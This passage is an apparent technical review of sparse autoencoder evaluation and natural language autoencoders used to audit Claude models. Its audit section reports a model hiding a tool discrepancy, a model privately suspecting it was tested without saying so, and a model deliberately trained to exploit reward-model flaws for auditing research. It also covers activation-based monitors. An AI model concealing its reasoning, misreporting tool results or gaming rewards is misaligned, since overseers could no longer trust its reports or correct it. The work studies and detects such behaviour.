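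The usual way to compare designs is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve, but this can favor the wrong autoencoder. If the L0 is too low for the data, an autoencoder that learned the true features perfectly would have higher error than one that mixes correlated features. In the second autoencoder, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

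Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average overlap between atoms, since mixing features makes atoms more alike. In their synthetic data, the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at roughly that L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence a lot of them are too sparse. But the overlap can be nearly constant over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out a bad L0 than for choosing the best one.

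### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three versions that each keep some part random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
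- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

If a test can detect whether an autoencoder has learned real features, the fully trained version should clearly beat the others on it. The table shows the averages of three runs for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
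|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

With JumpReLU, the explained variance was 85%, 79% and 58% for the first three rows. Causal editing refers to the RAVEL test from SAEBench. The automated interpretability score was 90% for the fully trained version and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

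No single baseline came close to the fully trained autoencoders on all four measures. The paper's summary says that the baselines match them on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but these scores come from different baselines. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on reconstruction and editing. The reconstruction and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing.

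The soft-frozen decoder's atoms can also move far from their random starting directions. Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within an atom's permitted range is below 10⁻³¹⁵. So the atoms can't point exactly at the features, but they can still learn a great deal about them, and the encoder is unrestricted. The 79% explained variance is therefore weak evidence about how well random directions work. A stricter limit of 0.95 is a better test. It lowered explained variance to 69% and the editing score to 0.681, while the probing score fell only slightly, to 0.637.

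The frozen decoder is the better test of whether the atoms matter. Its atoms really are random, apart from having the same overall covariance as the activations, and it leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as the fully trained version. Reconstruction error does distinguish learned atoms from random ones, then, even though it cannot pick out the correct dictionary among learned ones. Editing distinguishes them too. The score is the average of how often the edit works and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, and 0.554 is barely better. (At layer 19 and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained versions scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the close results there mean little.)

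Probing with one latent hardly distinguishes them. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin estimated that two single scores on this test must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the gap here is 0.029. But probing uses only the code, which in this baseline comes from a fully trained encoder. The result therefore shows that an autoencoder can do well at probing with the wrong atoms, but it doesn't show that random latents do well.

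The frozen encoder tests that second claim. With one latent, it scored 0.638, where guessing would score 0.5, so it kept about 60% of the fully trained version's advantage over guessing. That is a lot for random directions, but the probe selects the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and some will fit by luck. The descriptions were much worse, and only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

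Across all the models and layers in these tables, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than frozen ones in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so it is too strong to say that the frozen ones "match" them. The more modest conclusion, that good scores on these tests do not prove the features are real, is well supported for probing and interpretability. Chanin's synthetic experiments also support it. Nearly all of his trained autoencoders detected known features with over 99% accuracy when the probe could use 16 latents, but the average similarity between their atoms and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and recommend training the same baselines alongside any new design.

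### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another check randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated that latent.

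In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores and were also similar on several measures of reconstruction. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual embedding with fresh random noise, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random network still passes on information about its input, including which token it is reading, so a sparse autoencoder trained on one can find real features. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, while latents from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The autoencoders may well have described both kinds of network correctly. If so, the experiment shows only that high interpretability scores are not evidence of *learned* computation. A measure of how abstract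 the latents are, such as how many different tokens activate each one, does separate the two kinds of network.

### Disagreement between training runs

If the data and the loss determined the dictionary, training twice from different random starts should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two runs as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its atoms each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

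For a dictionary of 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared between runs. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were still easy to describe. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar latent in another run responded to something unrelated.

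Larger dictionaries agreed less from run to run than smaller ones. This counts against the idea that runs differ because the model has more features than the dictionary has latents, so each run finds a different sample of the real features. If that were the reason, larger dictionaries would cover more of the same features and should agree more. Splitting could account for the lower agreement, since a larger dictionary divides features more finely and can do so in more ways. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the loss.

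The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Longer training increased the overlap, and autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because a shared starting point can also produce it. For example, two frozen decoders with the same seed would match perfectly even though their atoms were never learned. Google DeepMind started every Gemma Scope autoencoder from the same random seed, so latents that match across its dictionaries may match partly for that reason.

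### Supposed reasoning features

Even a latent that is stable and easy to describe can have the wrong label. Several papers looked for "reasoning features" by comparing latents on step-by-step solutions with latents on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that this method tends to find latents that respond to words associated with reasoning, such as "wait" or "therefore".

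A simple calculation shows how a sparse code could miss reasoning. Suppose activations during reasoning contain a cue of strength 1 along one direction, plus a varied part with the same total strength spread over 100 other directions, so that each holds about 0.1. With λ = 0.4, shrinkage takes 0.2 off every latent. This leaves the cue at 0.8 but keeps only about 1% of the varied part's squared length. The calculation assumes one atom for each of these directions and no structure in the varied part, so it doesn't show that a sparse code must miss reasoning.

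Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each one, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text, inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each latent into ordinary text, and checked whether the latent became more active. Between 45% and 90% of the latents did, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects, and they scored each latent by the most effective of several insertion methods. In the main models, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the latents.

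They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, it generated a hypothesis about what the latent responds to, then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it and reworded real reasoning so that it should not. They found both kinds of counterexample for every latent, and none of the 248 was judged to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of textbook problems.

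This test is severe, with up to ten rounds of searching for each latent, and it would help to know how many latents for something simpler, such as French text, would pass it. Still, it shows that a large difference in activity between two kinds of text is poor evidence for what a latent means. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could still be spread over many latents or stored in a nonlinear form, which their tests of single latents would miss.

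### Does the dictionary have to be unique?

One reply to these results is that different dictionaries may describe the same subspace in different ways. Bilinear autoencoders gave nearly identical reconstructions across training runs while their individual latents varied. For ordinary autoencoders, however, a dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions will almost always span the whole activation space, so it is trivial for two of them to have the same span. The reply therefore matters only for smaller groups of latents, such as those that together represent one concept.

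Korznikov and colleagues partly tested this by letting the probe use five latents. The best frozen version scored 0.797, against 0.849 for the fully trained one. They consider the gap small, but the frozen version's margin over guessing, which would score 0.5, is 15% smaller than the trained version's. They also object that researchers label, steer and delete latents one at a time, so it matters whether individual latents mean anything.

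Ma, Mei and Sala could predict a model's behaviour better from single latents than from random mixtures in the same subspace. This is some evidence that the latents are the right features, since it should not have happened if every description of the subspace were equally good. However, several quite different dictionaries could still do equally well on such a test, and all of them could beat random mixtures.

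Paulo and Belrose accept that the dictionary isn't unique and suggest treating it as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. On this view, two runs could divide legal citations into different categories and both be accurate. This seems reasonable for forming hypotheses about a model that will be tested separately. It is much less useful for listing all of a model's features to prove, for instance, that the model will never lie. That proof would need a complete list, and about a third of the latents in each Pythia run were missing from all eight of the others.

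## How much fidelity each use needs

A complete account of a model's computation would need almost all of the information in its activations, but detecting French text requires only one latent that responds to French, and the rest of the reconstruction could be poor. Researchers haven't settled on a minimum fidelity for either use, and the numerical limits they do set are relative. For example, Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, accepted a new training method only if its squared error was at most 1% above that of an ordinary autoencoder.

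### Replacing one layer or many

The most demanding claim is that the latents explain how a model computes its output. Inserting the reconstruction at one layer tests only part of this, because it shows whether the latents at that layer carry what later layers need, but not how those layers turn it into a prediction. The effect of reconstruction error also depends on where the autoencoder is inserted. In the residual stream, everything the model has computed so far for a token has to pass through the autoencoder. At an MLP output, the residual stream carries earlier results past the autoencoder unchanged, so a worse reconstruction may do little harm.

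To describe the whole computation in terms of latents, researchers have to replace activations at every layer, and the errors build up. Each autoencoder after the first receives an input changed by earlier errors, and it may reconstruct these unfamiliar inputs less well. As a rough guide, if each replacement leaves the model's top prediction unchanged 97% of the time and failures are independent, replacing the activations at all 26 layers of a model leaves the prediction unchanged only 45% of the time.

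In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced every MLP output in an 18-layer model with predictions from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each transcoder latent takes input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. After the replacement, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a varied set of prompts. If failures at each layer were independent, a 96% success rate per layer would give the same result. So a method can look very accurate at each layer and still be a poor substitute for the whole model.

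### Training on the model's output

An autoencoder can also be trained directly to preserve the model's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted the reconstruction into the model during training. They kept the usual L1 penalty but replaced the squared error with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. The gradients pass back through the model's later layers, but only the autoencoder's weights change.

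For example, suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances 9 and 1. The later layers use only the second, and the autoencoder can keep only one. Training on squared error keeps the first, which leaves just 10% of the variance unexplained but loses everything the later layers use. Training on the KL loss instead keeps the second, so the prediction doesn't change at all, even though 90% of the variance is unexplained.

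Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 6 of GPT-2, each starting with 46,080 latents. The table compares three that damage the model's predictions to a similar degree.

| What the autoencoder learns to match | L0 | Latents in use | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

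At the same L0, between 50 and 300, both new versions added less than 45% as much loss as the standard autoencoder. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard autoencoder a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably improve it. The version that also matches later activations had latents at least as easy to interpret as the standard autoencoder's. Its atoms also overlapped slightly less, which suggests less feature splitting.

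A model can reach the same output through a different computation. The version trained on output alone left the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than the standard autoencoder did. Its reconstruction might, for instance, use a transformation that the model normally uses for something else. Its latents were also not robust across random seeds. These faults are serious in an autoencoder that should explain the original computation, and the third version in the table is meant to correct them. Its loss includes the squared error at all later layers, but not at the layer where the autoencoder sits. At the late layers, its errors were about as small as the standard autoencoder's.

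When researchers train an autoencoder on the same quantity they use to evaluate it, a low added loss is no longer independent evidence that the latents are the network's own features. Braun and colleagues reasonably defend the training method by arguing that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly. But Lee and Heimersheim's test on GPT-2 gives some reason to doubt that the latents are the network's own features, since moving an activation along the atoms of autoencoders trained this way affected the output no more than moving it along the atoms of ordinary autoencoders.

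End-to-end training may not need so much compute. In *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Karvonen found that a short final phase of training on KL divergence and squared error together gives much of the benefit of full end-to-end training.

### Keeping the error in the explanation

Researchers can already study a computation with imperfect autoencoders by keeping the residual error and treating it as a component. An activation equals its reconstruction plus the error e, so this accounts for the whole activation.

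In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues drew a network's computation as a graph whose nodes are latents at different layers, with an added error node for each residual error. With every node in place, the model behaves exactly as the original does, and researchers can estimate how much of an effect passes through the error nodes, which they don't understand.

The estimate uses g, the gradient of some output with respect to the activation, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each coordinate. Latent i contributes about zᵢ(dᵢ·g) to the output, and the error contributes about e·g. Suppose the output is the model's preference for "is" over "are", and the latents contribute 1.5 in total and the error 0.5. The latents then leave a quarter of the preference unexplained, even if e accounts for only 5% of the activation's variance.

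To score a small part of the graph, called a circuit, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values and computed

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty).

Here m is the measured behaviour, such as the preference for the correct verb, and "empty" means every node is set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits of about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

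But those circuits could include error nodes, so a high score does not mean that the latents explain the behaviour. When Marks and colleagues excluded the residual stream's error nodes, the best achievable score fell sharply. Excluding the error nodes of the MLP and attention outputs lowered it less, as expected if the residual stream carries information past those components. Braun and colleagues suspect that so much of the effect passes through errors because squared error makes autoencoders use their capacity on features that matter little to the model's computation.

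Anthropic's attribution graphs also have error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues build each graph for a single prompt. They add the transcoders' errors back at every layer and hold the attention patterns at their original values, so the output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. Without the added errors, the outputs matched only half the time. The exact match is a much weaker result than a match without them, because the corrections come from running the original model.

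Two scores measure how much a graph relies on its error nodes. The *completeness* score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents or input tokens rather than errors, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. The *replacement* score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error node.

The replacement score falls faster as the chain of computation gets longer. If errors supply 10% of the input at every node and each path has three steps, completeness is 90% but replacement is 0.9³, or 73%. With ten steps, replacement would be 35%. A graph can still contain a real mechanism when these scores are low, and researchers can test it by changing the relevant latents. But they can't rule out that an important step is hidden in an error node.

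### Detecting and steering one concept

Total error is a poor guide to how well a reconstruction preserves a single concept. A concept that accounts for 0.1% of the variance can be missing from a reconstruction that explains 99%, or present in one that explains 60%. It is more useful to compare the autoencoder with linear probes for detection and steering vectors for changing behaviour, neither of which needs an autoencoder. A steering vector can be as simple as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

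Several comparisons in 2025 were unfavorable to sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets, including with few labelled examples or incorrect labels, where a dictionary of ready-made concepts might help. Probes on latents performed best on some datasets. But adding them to the kinds of probe that a selection procedure could choose from for each dataset did not consistently improve results.

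In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a Google DeepMind team studied how to detect harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of text absent from their training data, while probes on a few latents generalised worse. Probes on the whole reconstruction also did worse than probes on the original activation, which is direct evidence that the residual error contained something useful for the task. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) it described a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress directly.

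*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) tested both concept detection and steering in Gemma 2 models. Differences between average activations were among the best detectors. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any intervention on the activations. Latents were not competitive at either task.

Later work suggests that part of the problem was the choice of latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pointed out in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* that a latent that responds to a concept in the input need not promote that concept in the output. When they discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. They used the same kind of dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, so poor fidelity alone can't explain the low earlier steering scores.

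Peng, Movva and colleagues gave a different reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). A probe needs labels, so someone must already have thought of the concept, whereas an autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for. A probe is still the better starting point for known concepts, which are common in practice, and this reply seems to concede those cases.

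### Keeping chosen information readable

The harmful-request probes failed partly because the reconstruction had lost information, even though the autoencoder was trained to minimise squared error. Deshpande (July 2026) asks how to prevent this loss without increasing the squared error, so that a linear probe trained on the reconstructions makes the same predictions as one trained on the original activations.

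Take n activations as the rows of a matrix X, and let y be a list of n target values, such as 1 for texts in French and 0 for others. The probe is a ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty λ on large weights. Its predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The matrix K_X doesn't depend on the target, so it summarises what every such probe would predict from X. If the reconstructions are the rows of X̂, the distortion for one target is

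‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖².

Squared error does not determine this quantity. Suppose the two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 0.5. One autoencoder reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one active latent per activation. For a target that is 1 on the first activation and 0 on the second, a probe trained on the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first. A probe trained on the first autoencoder's reconstructions predicts 0.69, a distortion of 0.037, while one trained on the second's still predicts 0.5. For the opposite target, the two autoencoders swap results.

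Deshpande's decoder-preserving autoencoder adds the average distortion over many random targets to the usual squared error. This changes how much the loss increases when a direction is left out. Leaving out a direction with variance s adds squared error proportional to s, and the average distortion it causes is (s/(s + 1))², with s measured in units of the ridge penalty.

| Variance along the direction (s) | Cost under squared error | Cost under distortion |
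|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |

Once a probe can read a direction well, extra variance along it hardly matters. Omitting a direction with s = 100 adds 100 times as much squared error as omitting one with s = 1, but only about four times as much distortion. Directions rank in the same order under both measures, so with random targets and a simple limit on the number of directions, either measure would lead to the same selection. Giving some targets more weight can change the order. In a synthetic test, giving more weight to a chosen family of targets cut their distortion by about a quarter, with no visible increase in squared error.

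Distortion can't fully replace squared error, which keeps the reconstruction in the original coordinates. If every activation is rotated in the same way, a new probe with its weights rotated to match makes the same predictions. But the language model's later layers have fixed weights, so they would receive inputs they were never trained to use.

Deshpande trained three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and about 32 active, changing only the loss within each pair. The new loss lowered distortion on new text by 10.6% to 11.4% and also lowered squared error very slightly. About two-thirds of random targets were clearly better preserved and about 9% clearly worse, so even a method designed to protect readable information preserves some of it less well.

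The benefit did not extend to every other use. Inserting the reconstructions into GPT-2 disturbed its predictions on ordinary text slightly less than before, but accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a task where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. In one pair trained on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents also did slightly worse. The targets were random values on groups of 128 tokens, so it is unclear how much the main result matters for real concepts. An autoencoder for a monitoring system would have to be tested on the concepts the system is meant to detect.

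### Descriptions in place of latents

In hypothesis generation, researchers can tolerate far more error if they check each idea by other means. They also benefit from a code that is easy to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore replaced the code with ordinary text. Their system, developed at Anthropic, has two language models:

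- **The encoder** receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
- **The decoder** reads only the description and returns a vector. It consists of the early layers of the model under study, up to the layer that produced the activation, followed by a linear map.

The encoder and decoder both start as copies of the model under study. Without further training they produce nonsense, because the encoder has never received an activation in its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries of texts, which they generated by asking Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model reading each text might be thinking about. After this training, the system explained 30% to 40% of the variance.

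The main training then minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. Gradients can't pass through written text, so the encoder learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind from which the decoder reconstructs best. The decoder learns at the same time by ordinary regression. Explained variance rose to between 60% and 80%. (These activations all had length 1, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for unscaled activations.)

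Those scores would be unimpressive for many sparse autoencoders, but they are a weak guide to which descriptions are most useful. Of three Claude models, Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the activation should hold. Differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret. Within each training run, explained variance and test scores rose together, though sometimes only a little. For example, one classification score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

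### Use in audits

Anthropic used the method while testing Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had translated prompts and untranslated answers, and they found such examples. The descriptions only had to help the researchers decide where to look, so they did not need to be accurate in detail.

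In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this explanation by showing that latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran.

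The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. Nobody can check these readings directly, but they changed in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. The rates are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the model held the belief, since sampling 100 tokens would have raised them.

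A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from invented research papers that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

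According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with access to the descriptions but not the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a flawed reward model.

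This is a real advantage, although the agents still failed in more than 85% of attempts. The successful descriptions may not have come from reading the activations, because the encoder started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, and its weights already contained the invented research. An auditor could still use a description that came from the weights, but it would be poor evidence of what a particular activation contained.

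### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

The researchers checked the descriptions' claims against the original text and found that a substantial share were false. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For one text on Korean historical records, the encoder's description included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention.

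The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while explained variance about doubled. The training objective does little to reduce false claims because descriptions only have to differ between activations in a way that the decoder can learn, and systematically false descriptions can do this as well as true ones. For example, if the encoder described every text about cats as being about dogs, and vice versa, the decoder could learn to swap them back and reconstruct every activation perfectly.

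In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even though explained variance kept rising. The readable style of the final descriptions therefore depends heavily on that training and on a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point it provides. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries also introduce unknown biases.

The researchers looked for signs that the two models had developed a private code. Explained variance fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or reordered the points, so the decoder seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Even a false statement can help the decoder, since the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing a true one hurt reconstruction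 more on average than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were true.

A linear decoder can also reconstruct well from a latent with a misleading label, but people add that label after training and can test it against the texts that activate the latent. In a natural language autoencoder, the label is the code from which the decoder reconstructs the activation, and a capable decoder can compensate for mistakes in the label. The encoder can also make inferences and describe something that the activation never contained.

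Researchers at Anthropic therefore read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and look for confirmation from other methods. The researchers based these rules on claims about the text, which they could check. It isn't known whether the rules work equally well for claims about what the model was thinking.

The method is also impractical for describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because the encoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation.

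Even so, demand for tools that read activations is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models are now based on tools that translate activations into text. As of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
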